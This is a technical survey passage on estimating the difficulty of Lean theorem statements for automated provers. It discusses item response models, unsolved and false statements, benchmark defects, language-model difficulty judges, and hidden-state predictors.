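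Sun and colleagues rank models by their overall success on a benchmark, then count how often a stronger model did worse than a weaker one on a single question. The rate of these reversals ranged from 4% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, to 26% on a medical exam. They also count how often a model did worse on a question that was easier overall than on a harder one. Both rates were below their limit of 30% on all 25 benchmarks, although that limit is lenient.

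They also used the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, to test whether adding discriminations was worthwhile. It favoured the one-parameter model on 21 of the 25 benchmarks. The four exceptions were all in mathematics, and three of them were among the four benchmarks with 32 attempts per question. On the other 32-attempt benchmark, the two models were practically tied. The one-parameter model may therefore have scored better elsewhere partly because 4 or 8 attempts were too few to reveal differences in discrimination. Evaluators of Lean provers often make more attempts than that, so their data will probably show such differences.

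Sun and colleagues set the four exceptions aside because the two-parameter fits showed signs of numerical trouble. The trouble was severe for a benchmark of Chinese university entrance questions, with 983 flagged steps out of 4,000, compared with between 2 and 18 for the three competition sets. Quirks of individual models could also explain why the two-parameter fits did better on the criterion, since with many attempts per question almost any added flexibility will improve the result.

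The evidence on how many abilities to model is less clear. Sun and colleagues tried models with two and three abilities on 15 of the smaller benchmarks, and nearly all the fits failed to converge. Their data couldn't support such estimates, but this doesn't show that one ability is enough. Models with several abilities are prone to this failure in any case, because swapping or reversing the abilities gives equally good solutions, so separate runs can settle on different ones.

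Paquin and Jain avoided this by deciding in advance which questions belong to which ability. They assigned MMLU's science and mathematics subjects to one ability and the remaining subjects to another. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, yet the two-ability model predicted held-out answers better than a one-ability model did. Someone who picked the top 50 models by overall score would miss about 22% of the top 50 for science and mathematics. The same design would suit Lean statements, grouped by Mathlib's subject areas, if each area had enough statements that some provers can prove and others can't.

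## Statements that no prover solves

An item response model needs at least one success to place a statement on its scale, and many machine-written statements have none. In Onda and colleagues' test, 145 of 192 conjectures went unproved, as did 127 of the 488 theorems in miniF2F-Graded. A statement can go unproved for several reasons, some of them unrelated to its difficulty.

### What zero successes can mean

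A statement that no prover solves may be false, sometimes because the source problem is already wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem from the Lean benchmark ProverBench whose English text swaps two variables in the formula for an equation's solutions, so even a perfect translation would be false.

A true problem can also become false when it is translated into Lean. Another of their examples comes from FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 Lean statements. Let M be the set of numbers a² + 1 and N the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The original problem is to prove that N contains all of M and more. The Lean version uses natural numbers, for which subtraction stops at zero, so 1 − 4 is 0. The smallest element of N is then 5, but M still contains 2, so the claim is false.

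Mistranslation can also make a statement easier to prove. In an early version of CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, one theorem assumed that no number below N is a period of a certain infinite word. In Lean, zero counts as a period of every word, so the assumption is contradictory and implies anything. A model used the contradiction to prove the theorem in a few lines.

A statement can also be independent, meaning the axioms neither prove nor refute it. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that takes one line to state in Lean. In *Formal Conjectures*, Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) present a public collection of research-level Lean statements. They plan to let users vote on whether an open problem is true, false or independent of ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory.

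Other statements are true but need facts that the library lacks. *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science* offers a rare direct test of this. Its equations mix ordinary arithmetic with bitwise operations on 32-bit numbers. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B solved 12 of 100 such equations when the prompt included a custom library of lemmas, and none without it. (OpenAI's o4-mini solved 2 with the library and 4 without, so the lemmas don't help every model.)

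Finally, the statement may be true and within the prover's reach, but only with a larger budget. The causes differ in what further search could achieve:

| Cause | Could a longer search find a proof? | Does a disproof exist? |
|---|---|---|
| False | No | Yes |
| Misformalized | Only if the error left it true | Only if the error made it false |
| Independent of the axioms | No | No |
| Missing library material | Yes, if the prover builds the theory itself | No |
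| True but beyond the budget | Yes | No |

### Why the fitted difficulty is infinite

In the one-parameter model, a prover of ability θ fails all n attempts at a statement of difficulty b with probability

```
L(b) = (1 − σ(θ − b))^n
```

The likelihood of seeing only failures rises with the statement's difficulty b and never reaches a peak. For a prover of ability 3 that fails all 128 attempts, it is 0.2% at b = 6, 42% at b = 8, 89% at b = 10 and 98% at b = 12. The best-fitting difficulty is therefore infinite, and adding more provers that also fail doesn't change this.

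A prior makes the estimate finite by treating extreme difficulties as unlikely in advance. The table gives the most probable difficulty for the same prover under Gaussian priors with mean 0:

| Standard deviation of the prior | After 128 failures | After 1,280 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 10.6 |

Widening the prior from 1 to 4 changes the rating more than making ten times as many attempts does. The narrowest prior, which Sun and colleagues use, also fits the data badly. With it, the estimated difficulty is 6.0, and at that difficulty the chance of 128 failures in a row would be only about 0.2%.

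These calculations don't depend on the statement itself. If the same provers make the same number of attempts at every statement, all the unsolved ones get the same rating. When the number of attempts varies, the rating reflects that number. A famous conjecture that attracted ten times as many attempts as an obscure one would be rated about two units harder for that reason alone.

### How many unsolved statements are false

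The share of false statements is larger among the unsolved than in the whole collection, because provers remove only true ones. Suppose a collection has 1,000 statements, of which 30% are false, and provers solve 80% of the true ones. The evaluator then tries to prove the negation of everything left and succeeds for 60% of the false statements. (All these percentages are invented for illustration.)

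| | True | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All statements | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Unsolved | 140 | 300 | 68% |
| Still undecided after attempts at the negation | 140 | 120 | 46% |

Trying to prove the negations filters out many false statements, but 120 of the 260 that remain are also false. Treating all 260 as the hardest in the collection would be wrong for those 120.

An unsolved statement is more likely to be false when the provers are stronger. If they solved 95% of the true statements instead of 80%, only 35 true ones would remain, and false statements would make up 90% of the unsolved set before the attempts to prove the negations and 77% after. Discarding easy statements to make a test set harder also raises the share of false ones, since any statement a prover solves easily is true.

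### Proving the negation

Provers have attempted negations for several years. *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) searches for a proof and a disproof of each machine-translated statement in parallel, and stops when either search succeeds. This was meant to avoid using the whole budget on a false statement, and the disproofs also served as training data. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) applies the method to statements that remain unsolved. *FaithformBench* (2026) gives each statement and its negation to DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, with two attempts at each, and records the result as proved, refuted or inconclusive.

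The exact form of the negation matters. For a theorem that every x satisfying hypothesis H has property C, there are two candidates:

```
∀ x, H x → ¬ C x        -- negate the conclusion only
¬ (∀ x, H x → C x)      -- negate the whole statement
```

The first form is often too strong. Some pairs of semi-open sets have a semi-open intersection and others do not, so searching for a proof of the first form would never refute the false claim that all pairs do. The first form can also be provable when the theorem is true. This happens if nothing satisfies H, and treating that proof as a disproof would mean rejecting a true statement. The second form avoids both problems.

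*FaithformBench* negates the whole statement. *DeepSeek-Prover* describes two searches, the second of which keeps the hypotheses and negates only the conclusion. *Ax-Prover* (2025) reports a case of the same kind, a machine-translated problem about four primes below 100 whose sum was supposed to be 190. The agent kept the hypotheses and proved that the sum is not 190. That proof refutes the original statement only if some four primes satisfy the hypotheses.

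*MechGeo* reports the clearest yield. In one run on 200 machine-translated geometry statements, its agent proved 145, refuted 45 and left 10 undecided. So at least 45 of the 55 unproved statements, or 82%, were false. Even if the other 10 were false too, the agent refuted 82% of the false statements, well above the 60% in the invented example. Geometry may be a favourable case, since its problems often leave out conditions such as three points not lying on a line, and a single degenerate figure is then a counterexample. The result also depends on the setup, as the same agent proved only 67 of the same statements in the paper's comparison where all the agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

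An agent that may choose between proving and disproving can give up on the proof too early. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the prover to switch to disproving only when it has a counterexample it can check in Lean or a rigorous proof of the negation. The prompt calls it a fallacy to conclude that a statement is false because one can't prove it. It also tells the prover to prefer a proof of the negation, which Lean's kernel checks like any other theorem.

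The opposite mistake is to keep trying to prove a false statement. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports three false statements, found while building a Lean library for statistical learning theory, that had passed several rounds of review by the AI agent. In each case the agent kept leaving `sorry` in the proof and proposed increasingly drastic restructuring until a human built a counterexample. *AI4SLT* recommends treating a persistent `sorry` as a reason to recheck the statement.

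### Defects in published benchmarks

Errors occur in published benchmarks as well as in machine-written statements. In June 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five Lean benchmarks in 13 released versions, with 10,318 problems in total. Their automatic checkers look for patterns such as division by a number that might be zero. For each match, the checkers try to prove in Lean that the problem can't arise, and report a finding if the proof fails. They reported 4,833 findings, many of them false alarms, because a statement may include the necessary condition in a form that the checker misses.

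Stronger, mechanical evidence supports 398 findings, but only 79 of these are counterexamples, which show that a statement is false. Half of the 398 (199, all in ProverBench) concern files that declare their own axioms. A prover can cite such an axiom as if it were proved, which tends to make a problem easier. Others are theorems with contradictory hypotheses, which are also easy to prove. The total includes some problems more than once because the versions overlap.

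In the full FormalMath collection, the checkers found counterexamples to 55 statements, about 1% of the total. The real share of false statements is probably higher, because the search covers only small cases, such as the integers from −10 to 10.

To see how much such errors affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 problems with certified defects. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, but they solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions, respectively. The originals had therefore lowered the benchmark scores without measuring the provers' ability. But each prover still failed on at least 17 of the corrected problems, so finding a defect doesn't mean that the intended problem is easy.

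Human reviewers, including these auditors, can also misjudge a statement. One of their main examples of a defect is an exercise about linear maps whose Lean version omits the assumption that the space is finite-dimensional. They say the result need not hold without this assumption, but it does, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, whatever the dimension. The Lean version is therefore a correct and more general theorem than the exercise.

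### Asking a language model which statements are false

Checking thousands of statements by hand takes a lot of work, so some researchers use a language model instead. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* to prepare training problems for SGS, a method in which a model generates simpler problems to help it solve hard ones. They started with a large set of machine-translated problems and removed those that a 7-billion-parameter prover solved in more than half of eight attempts. They then ran the stronger Kimina-Prover-Preview eight times on each remaining problem and eight times on its negation, and dropped every problem it refuted and every problem it proved more than twice.

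From the rest they drew 5,000 problems at random and asked GPT-5 mini to label each as solvable, unknown or unsolvable. They removed the 1,677 labelled unsolvable and kept the other 3,323, including those labelled unknown. So even after eight attempts to prove each negation, the model labelled a third of the problems unsolvable. That share is plausible, since the earlier steps had removed many true statements, but the labels could still be wrong.

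The judge may accept a false statement because it overlooks that subtraction stops at zero. It may also miss a contradiction between hypotheses and reject a statement that is trivially provable, although under the prompt such a problem counts as solvable. Finally, it may reject a true statement because it can't work out a proof. This last error would be especially harmful to difficulty ratings, because it would presumably affect the hardest true statements most often.

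We can't tell from the number of rejections how often the judge was wrong. If it catches 95% of false statements, 1,677 rejections would roughly fit a sample with 1,500 false statements and a judge that rejects 7% of the true ones, but would fit about equally well with 750 false statements and a 23% rejection rate for true ones.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave language models a related task, checking 92 pairs of English problems and Lean statements for six types of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. GPT-5.2 with reasoning found 91%, and 24% of its reports were correct. Both did poorly on outright mistranslations, which can make a statement unprovable. Bailey and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a different task, showing it only the Lean statement and asking whether a proof exists. Still, these results are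 a reason to check a sample of the rejected statements by hand.

A statement that passes the filter can still be false. A standard reinforcement learning run never solved 1,346 of the 3,323 problems. SGS later proved nearly a tenth of those 1,346, so these are true, but whether the rest are true is still open.

### Collections without a ranking

Some statements with a pass rate of zero are true. *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science* asks provers to show either that a small Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, halts or that it runs forever. The right answer can be determined in advance because mathematicians have established the largest number of steps that any halting machine with up to four states can take. A machine that is still running after that many steps will never halt. All 200 statements are therefore true.

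Three provers with about 7 billion parameters, Goedel-Prover-SFT, Leanabell-Prover and Kimina-Prover-Preview-7B, solved none of the 200 statements, so any difficulty rating based on their results would be the same for every statement. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B solved 115. Its successes fell from 34 of 50 for machines with one state to 25 of 50 for machines with four, so its results contain some information about relative difficulty.

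Some of these failures had little to do with Turing machines. Goedel-Prover-SFT sometimes output a theorem about an unrelated number sequence, and Kimina-Prover-Preview renamed a function that the statement depended on. The 16 attempts are also weaker evidence than 16 independent failures would be, because the evaluators ran the open models with greedy decoding, which made the attempts nearly identical. The 17% upper bound on the pass rate assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't apply here.

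Formal Conjectures is a more extreme case. Of its 2,615 statements, 1,029 are open research problems. Provers start each release with a score of 0% on these by definition, because a problem with a known solution moves to another category. The pass rate is therefore the same for a minor question from a recent paper and a famous conjecture that mathematicians have failed to settle for a century.

By the time of the paper, the contributors had fixed 291 misformalizations. In 48% of these the formalizer had misrepresented the problem, for example by omitting a hypothesis, and in 35% the formalizer had overlooked how Lean treats a type or operation. Most of the rest came from unstated conventions or errors in the source. To find misformalizations, the maintainers regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, on both the statements and their negations. Firsching and colleagues say that inspecting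 the results mostly turns up misformalizations, so after a sudden success on an open problem, the statement needs to be checked before the problem is counted as solved.

The same systems can be compared on problems with known solutions. In a random sample of 100 such research problems, AlphaProof proved 45 with 1,000 simulations per attempt and 50 with 16,000, while a newer DeepMind agent proved 66. For the open problems, Firsching and colleagues plan to record when someone first posed each one and to let users vote on its difficulty. These human judgments would not be based on pass rates.

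### Reporting a bound

The simplest remedy is to publish a lower bound in place of a rating. After 128 failures, the pass rate is at most 2.3% with 95% confidence. In the one-parameter model, a pass rate of at most p means that the difficulty is at least

```
θ + ln((1 − p) / p)
```

For p = 2.3% the second term is about 3.7, so a prover of ability 3 gives a difficulty of at least 6.7. Ten times as many failures would raise the bound to about 9.1. The strongest prover largely determines the bound, since 128 failures by a prover of ability −1 only show that the difficulty is at least 2.7.

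The bound remains correct when the statement is false, since a false statement is in effect infinitely difficult. But it assumes that the failures are independent and that the prover attempted the problem. Failures caused by Kimina-Prover-Preview renaming a function, for example, would produce a bound that reflects poor copying rather than difficulty. Bounds also don't break ties, because statements with the same record get the same bound.

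### Searching longer on a random sample

An evaluator can extend the search for a random sample of the unsolved statements and estimate how many of the rest a longer search would solve. Pythagoras-Prover's results on PutnamBench show how precise such an estimate would be. The prover left 624 problems unsolved after 32 attempts at each, and it had solved 45 of these by 2,048 attempts. A longer search on 50 random problems from the 624 would have taken 8% as much compute as one on all of them and found three or four proofs on average. With four proofs, the 95% interval for the share of the 624 solvable by the longer search would run from 2% to 19%, or from about 14 problems to 120. The sample would show that a longer search can solve some of the group, but it would give only a rough estimate of how many.

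The sample has to be random, because the estimate will be too high if the evaluator chooses statements that look promising. The search produces individual ratings only for the sampled statements it solves.

Formal Conjectures includes a random sample of 100 open problems, and the tested systems solve none of them. This is partly because the maintainers reclassify a problem once someone solves it, so the sample contains only problems that had already survived earlier attempts. The zero score therefore doesn't establish that these systems could solve fewer than about 3% of all the open problems.

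### Rating easier versions

When provers cannot solve the full statement, they may still solve a weaker version or a special case. Formal Conjectures encourages contributors to include these. For example, Hadamard matrices are square tables of 1s and −1s in which any two rows are perpendicular, and the conjecture is that they exist for every size 4k. Mathematicians have settled all cases up to k = 166, and the case k = 167 is open. Special cases also help find errors, since a disproof of a case known to be true suggests that a definition is wrong.

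A general theorem implies its special cases, so its shortest proof can't be much shorter than the shortest proof of any of them. If difficulty is measured by proof length, a hard special case therefore gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the general theorem. Pass rates may not follow this order. For example, induction sometimes works only on the more general claim, so a prover may succeed on the general theorem and fail on the special case.

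Extrapolating from easy parts to the whole is riskier still. *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science* split the proofs of 10 equations into 356 steps and asked two models to choose the right lemma for each. The models also attempted 100 full equations with the lemmas available. If a proof has about 36 steps and each succeeds independently, the step results predict the following:

| Model | Steps correct | Predicted share of full proofs | Equations solved |
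|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.9% | 67% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 72.5% | about 0.001% | 12% |

One prediction is too high and the other too low, and together they rank the two models in the wrong order. Choosing a lemma from a list is easier than planning a proof, and a prover can also find a proof that doesn't use the listed steps.

SGS gives some evidence that well-chosen relatives are informative. For each unsolved problem, a model writes a simpler one that should help with it. Bailey and colleagues looked at the last 300 problems that SGS solved. As the prover got closer to solving a problem, the problem's simpler relatives were more often solvable but not easy for it. An evaluator might use such a trend to guess which unsolved problems are closest to being solved. However, the analysis covers only problems that the prover eventually solved. The same trend might appear for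 problems that it never solves, because the prover improves throughout training.

### Borrowing from similar statements

A rating could also come from a neighbouring statement whose pass rate is known. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, make the idea of a neighbour precise. They imagine a graph in which every theorem is a point. Two theorems x and y may be joined only if their success rates are close for every prover f in a given class:

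```
|succ(x, f) − succ(y, f)| ≤ ε
```

If a prover solves y on 40% of attempts and ε is 5 percentage points, its pass rate on x must lie between 35% and 45%. If x were two steps from y in the graph, the range would widen to between 30% and 50%.

The bound is least useful for hard statements. If the pass rate on y is 2%, the pass rate on x can be anything from 0 to 7%. Because that range includes 0, it has no upper limit on the difficulty scale, and x could still be false. A false statement satisfies the condition with every true statement whose pass rate is at most ε for every prover.

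Finding the neighbours poses a deeper problem. If y has a pass rate above ε and x is a neighbour of y, the pass rate on x must be greater than zero, so x has a proof. Anyone who could confirm the link would therefore already know that x is true. Chen and Li assume that an algorithm can list a theorem's neighbours efficiently. That is reasonable for their purpose, which is to show mathematically when a prover that trains on neighbouring theorems can keep expanding what it proves. They don't propose the graph as a way to rate statements, and they don't test it on real provers.

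In practice, an evaluator would have to guess the neighbours from the statements' wording. The claim about α-open sets, which mathematicians have proved, differs in only one definition from the claim about semi-open sets, which is false.

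## Predicting difficulty from the statement alone

Proof attempts take a lot of computation, and they don't help to rank the statements that every prover fails on. *OProver* (2026), for example, describes a collection of 1.77 million distinct Lean statements for training a prover. If each attempt were as long as Pythagoras-Prover's average on PutnamBench, 32 attempts per statement would generate about a trillion tokens. Someone who could predict difficulty from a statement's text would avoid most of this computation, and could reserve large searches for the statements that need them. The prediction can come from features that a program counts or from a language model that reads the statement.

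### Features that a program can count

A structural proxy is a feature of the statement itself that stands in for difficulty. Several are easy to compute, and each can mislead:

| Feature | Why it might track difficulty | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters or tokens | Longer statements tend to have more conditions | Length depends on notation |
| Depth of the expression tree | Deep nesting gives a prover more layers to unfold | One defined word can hide several layers |
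| Number of quantifiers and hypotheses | "For every x there is a y" calls for a construction | An extra hypothesis is also an extra fact to use |
| Rarity of the library concepts | Rare concepts have fewer lemmas and training examples | Mathlib may already contain the result |

The expression tree shows how Lean builds a statement from smaller expressions, and its size depends on when one measures it. In the earlier example about α-open sets, `AlphaOpen` is one symbol in the source text but stands for three nested operations. Lean's elaborator then adds types and other arguments that the author never wrote. Rarity is also unreliable. *MathAdv* found that some successful proofs are short because a library result closely matches the statement and already contains most of the argument.

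Here are two Lean statements of similar length:

```
example (a b : ℝ) : (a + b)^6 = a^6 + 6*a^5*b + 15*a^4*b^2
    + 20*a^3*b^3 + 15*a^2*b^4 + 6*a*b^5 + b^6 := by
  ring

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (hn : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by
  sorry
```

The tactic `ring` proves the first statement at once, and would still prove it if a larger exponent made it several times longer. The second statement is Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. Replacing `Even` with `Odd` in the second leaves almost every structural feature unchanged but makes it false, because 11 is not the sum of two primes.

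### How well the features predict success

Few measurements have been published for Lean, and most don't isolate the statement. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) plots success against the length of the surrounding source code in seven Lean projects. Longer contexts were associated with more failures in most projects. The pattern was strongest in Carleson, where most theorems with more than 40,000 characters of context went unproved, and weak in two projects whose contexts are nearly all short. Long contexts may distract the prover, but they also tend to come with more complex theorems, so the plots can't show how much length itself matters.

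*M2F* (2026) comes closer by plotting code length against outcome for the 100 problems of FATE-H, an algebra benchmark. But its system solved 96 automatically and one more with expert help, and one of the other three was misstated. That leaves too few failures to measure a correlation with anything.

The best evidence comes from altering a statement while keeping the mathematics nearly the same. *EvolProver* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports results on Ineq-Comp, a benchmark of 75 inequalities and 150 altered versions of them. One alteration turns f(x) > g(x) into f(x) + f(y) > g(x) + g(y), which a person can prove by applying the original twice and adding the results. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proved 34.4% of the originals and 6.7% of the altered versions, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 66.2% and 44.5%. Extra variables and terms therefore seem to lower pass rates, though some of the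 alterations are algebraic rewrites that don't necessarily lengthen the statement. The newer prover's pass rate fell by a much smaller proportion, so a formula that predicts difficulty from length would probably have to be refitted for each prover.

Published correlations are also scarce for classical provers, although the data are public. TPTP's problem files list syntactic counts, such as the number of formulas and their maximum depth, next to the rating. Developers mostly use such features to choose a search strategy. The clearest result of this kind is for language models working outside Lean. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that the models' accuracy on one ProofGrid task fell rapidly as the total size of the syntax trees for the premises and goal grew.

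Proof length predicts difficulty much better, but it is unknown until someone finds a proof. *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (2024) reports that Goedel-Prover proved 79.5% of lemmas whose known proofs have one or two lines, 8.9% of those with six to ten, and none of the longer ones. In *Generating Correctness Proofs with Neural Networks* (2019), a prover for the Coq proof assistant completed 35% of proofs with at most ten commands and about 3% of longer ones. Even when known, length can be a coarse guide. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) points out that Mathlib's contributors often compress their proofs, so proofs of one or two lines still vary widely in difficulty.

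### Language models as judges

Unlike a symbol count, a language model can take a statement's meaning into account. *OProver* used a model to label the statements in its collection by level, and 27.1% were elementary, 48.9% high school, 19.2% undergraduate and 4.8% graduate. These labels describe the mathematics involved, which can be a poor guide to how hard a statement is to prove. Goldbach's conjecture uses only school concepts but is still unproved, and the human difficulty levels for MATH problems barely correlated with the pass rates of Lean provers.

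In *FVSpec*, Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled items easy or hard by predicting how difficult they would be to prove. The three models tested solved an average of 70 of 100 easy items and 49 of 100 hard ones. For a single model with those average scores, the gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The labels are still of little use for predicting individual outcomes. Predicting success on every easy item and failure on every hard one would be right for 121 of the 200 items (70 successes and 51 failures), while always predicting success would be right for 119. The labels have a ROC-AUC of 0.61. This is the probability that a randomly chosen unsolved item has a harder label than a randomly chosen solved one, counting ties as half, and it is 0.5 for random labels and 1 for perfect ones.

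The gap may also be a poor measure of how hard single statements are. Each item has eight theorems on average, and a model must deal with all of them to solve the item. If hard items had twice as many theorems as easy ones, but the theorems were equally hard and the outcomes independent, the success rate would fall from 70% on easy items to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, on hard ones, which is exactly what the models scored. The judge's input included the number of theorems and lines, and the items it labelled hard do have longer Lean files. Comparing items with equal numbers of theorems would show how much of the gap remains.

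Tian and colleagues use a judge more narrowly, to remove easy problems from machine-written training data. DeepSeek-V3 reads a Lean statement with its English description and decides whether it is "low-difficulty". The prompt lists simple calculations, simple algebraic manipulations, one-step linear equations in one variable, and inequalities with an easy sum-of-squares proof. Lean has tactics for much of this, including `norm_num`, `ring`, `linarith` and `nlinarith`. They run quickly, and when one succeeds it also proves the statement. The filter doesn't rank the statements it keeps, and the paper's ablation experiments test the whole data pipeline rather than the filter alone. To choose problems for reinforcement learning, Tian and colleagues used measured pass rates, keeping the 2,718 problems that their model proved in some attempts but fewer than half.

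The same pipeline uses models to write harder versions of known theorems, but they can misjudge difficulty. One published example defines a sequence by u₀ = 133, u₁ = 3059 and uₙ₊₂ = 155uₙ₊₁ − 1584uₙ, and the task is to prove that 133 divides every term. This is easy, although the statement looks more elaborate than a typical exercise. Both starting values are multiples of 133, since 3059 = 23 × 133, and the rule preserves this, so a short induction finishes the proof.

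Tests in other fields also suggest that models are poor at judging difficulty directly. Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, had GPT-4o label 1,825 programming problems as easy, medium or hard. It was right on 37.75% of them, while a small statistical model trained on numeric and textual features reached 86%. The small model had the advantage of training on labelled problems, but GPT-4o's score is not far above the one in three expected from random guessing. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, in *Take Out Your Calculators*, likewise found that language models are poor at directly judging how hard mathematics questions are for school students. They got promising results by having a model answer the questions while playing students of different abilities, but this method, like measuring pass rates, requires attempts at each question.

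### Comparing statements in pairs

A judge may find it easier to say which of two problems is harder than to put a number on one. *Question Difficulty Ranking for Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension* (2024) tried both methods. In the absolute version, the model scores a question from 1 to 10 several times, and the rating is the average score. In the comparative version, the model compares the question with several others chosen at random, and the rating is the number of times it picks the question as harder. On 658 questions, ChatGPT-3.5's comparative ratings had a rank correlation of 0.404 with the true difficulty, compared with 0.183 for its absolute ratings, according to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026).

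Counting wins is unfair when questions face different opponents. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each statement a score s and assuming that

```
P(the judge picks i as harder than j) = σ(s_i − s_j)
```

where σ is the same curve as in the one-parameter item response model. A fitting program then finds the scores that best explain all the verdicts together. Suppose statement X wins 8 of 10 comparisons against statements with a score of −1, and Y wins 5 of 10 against statements with a score of 1. The fitted scores are about 0.4 for X and 1 for Y, so Y ranks as harder despite having fewer wins.

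The correction matters most when the judge compares only some of the pairs. The 4,028 statements rated by Liu and colleagues form about 8.1 million pairs, but putting each statement in 20 comparisons would take only 40,280. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* reports that Bradley–Terry scores and win rates did almost equally well with all pairs available, but that Bradley–Terry had a small, consistent advantage with only a subset.

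Models also tend to favour an option because of its position in the pair, a bias that *Who can we trust?* (2026) identifies as a problem for Bradley–Terry fits. An evaluator can reduce it by presenting each pair in both orders. But more comparisons don't correct a misconception that affects every verdict. If a judge believes longer statements are harder, extra comparisons will only produce a more precise ranking by length.

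Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons*, apply the idea to problems without known answers, motivated by the demand for ever harder synthetic data. Unproved Lean statements are a similar case, but a judge's success on famous problems would be weak evidence that the method works on such statements. A model's training data describes Goldbach's conjecture as open, so the model can rate it as hard from memory, which it can't do for a new conjecture of equal difficulty.

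### Predictors that use a model's hidden states

As a language model processes a statement, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Hidden states may contain information about difficulty that is missing from the model's output when it is prompted for a difficulty rating. A researcher can train a small predictor on the hidden states for problems of known difficulty, then apply it to a new problem without having the model generate an answer.

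Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, trained a two-layer network to estimate the quality of a model's eventual answer from its last-layer hidden state. During training, the network makes an estimate at every token of the model's answer. Each estimate is adjusted towards the next one, and the last towards the actual score. For a new question, it needs only the state after the model has read the question. Zhu and colleagues counted a question as easy if the model answered it correctly on three out of three attempts. These are some of the ROC-AUC values for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images:

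| Dataset | Hidden-state predictor | Asking the model itself | Asking another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, general questions | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| ScienceQA, science questions | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| MathVista, visual mathematics | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

Asking the model to predict difficulty was about as accurate as guessing, although predictions from its hidden states were fairly accurate. Asking another model was slightly less accurate than guessing. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026) gives a likely reason, which is that another model can misjudge what is hard for the first.

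Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, predicted problem difficulty with linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's hidden state. They tested 60 models on problems from *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), which has standardised difficulty labels. The best probes' predictions had rank correlations with the labels of 0.88 on AMC competition problems and 0.81 on Codeforces programming problems, where the labels are based on human performance. The best correlation was 0.58 on GSM8K school word problems, where the labels are based on language model performance.

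Lugoloobi and Russell infer that models represent human difficulty better than difficulty for other models. But the datasets differ in their range of difficulty as well as in the source of their labels. Competition problems range from routine to very hard, which makes high correlations easier to achieve, while GSM8K problems are all at school level. Zhu and colleagues' results also suggest that a model's own successes are quite predictable. A Lean panel might therefore need a separate predictor for each prover, with the predicted pass rates combined afterwards.

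Neither study tested Lean statements or theorem provers, so it is unknown whether the method transfers to them. *MathAdv* found provers failing because they cited nonexistent library results or chose commands that couldn't prove the current claim. The method may not transfer well, because a hidden state computed before the proof begins may contain little information about such mistakes. Testing it would take little compute, since ProofGap already has results from eight attempts by Goedel-Prover-V2-8B at each of 26,116 steps. The remaining work would be to run the prover once over each step to record its hidden states, then train a predictor on some of the source problems and test it on others.

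### Testing a predictor where no labels exist

A predictor that does well on a random sample of solved statements may still fail on unsolved ones, because the solved statements are easier. Training only on solved statements also discards evidence about what makes a statement hard. If provers solve 90 of 100 short statements and 30 of 100 long ones, the best evidence that length matters is the 70 long statements they didn't solve. Those should stay in the training data as censored results, meaning that their difficulty is known only to be above some bound.

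The type of predictor also affects how high a rating can go. Models built from decision trees, such as the one Tabib and Deedar used, can hardly produce a rating above the highest in their training data. At best, they would rate every unsolved statement as hard as the hardest solved ones. A linear probe can produce higher ratings, but only by extrapolating the trend in its training data.

A fairer test would hide some of the known successes from the predictor. An evaluator could train it on which PutnamBench problems Pythagoras-Prover solved in 32 attempts each, then have it rank the 624 that the prover didn't solve. A useful predictor should rate the 45 of these that the prover solved within 2,048 attempts as easier than most of the other 579. The test isn't very sensitive, because random ratings would give an ROC-AUC between 0.41 and 0.59 about 95% of the time. A predictor as good as FVSpec's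 labels, at 0.61, would score just above that range. The evaluator should also compare the predictor with simple alternatives such as statement length, since a complicated model may do little more than measure length.

Testing a predictor on statements that no current prover can solve requires waiting for later provers. The evaluator publishes the ratings before anyone has solved the statements, then checks whether later provers solve the easier-rated ones first. Bailey and colleagues' results suggest that this could yield enough data, as their method eventually proved nearly a tenth of 1,346 problems that a standard training run had never solved. The later prover should be unrelated to the panel that supplied the training labels, because a predictor trained on one family's failures could accurately predict how the next prover in that family will perform and still be wrong about other provers.

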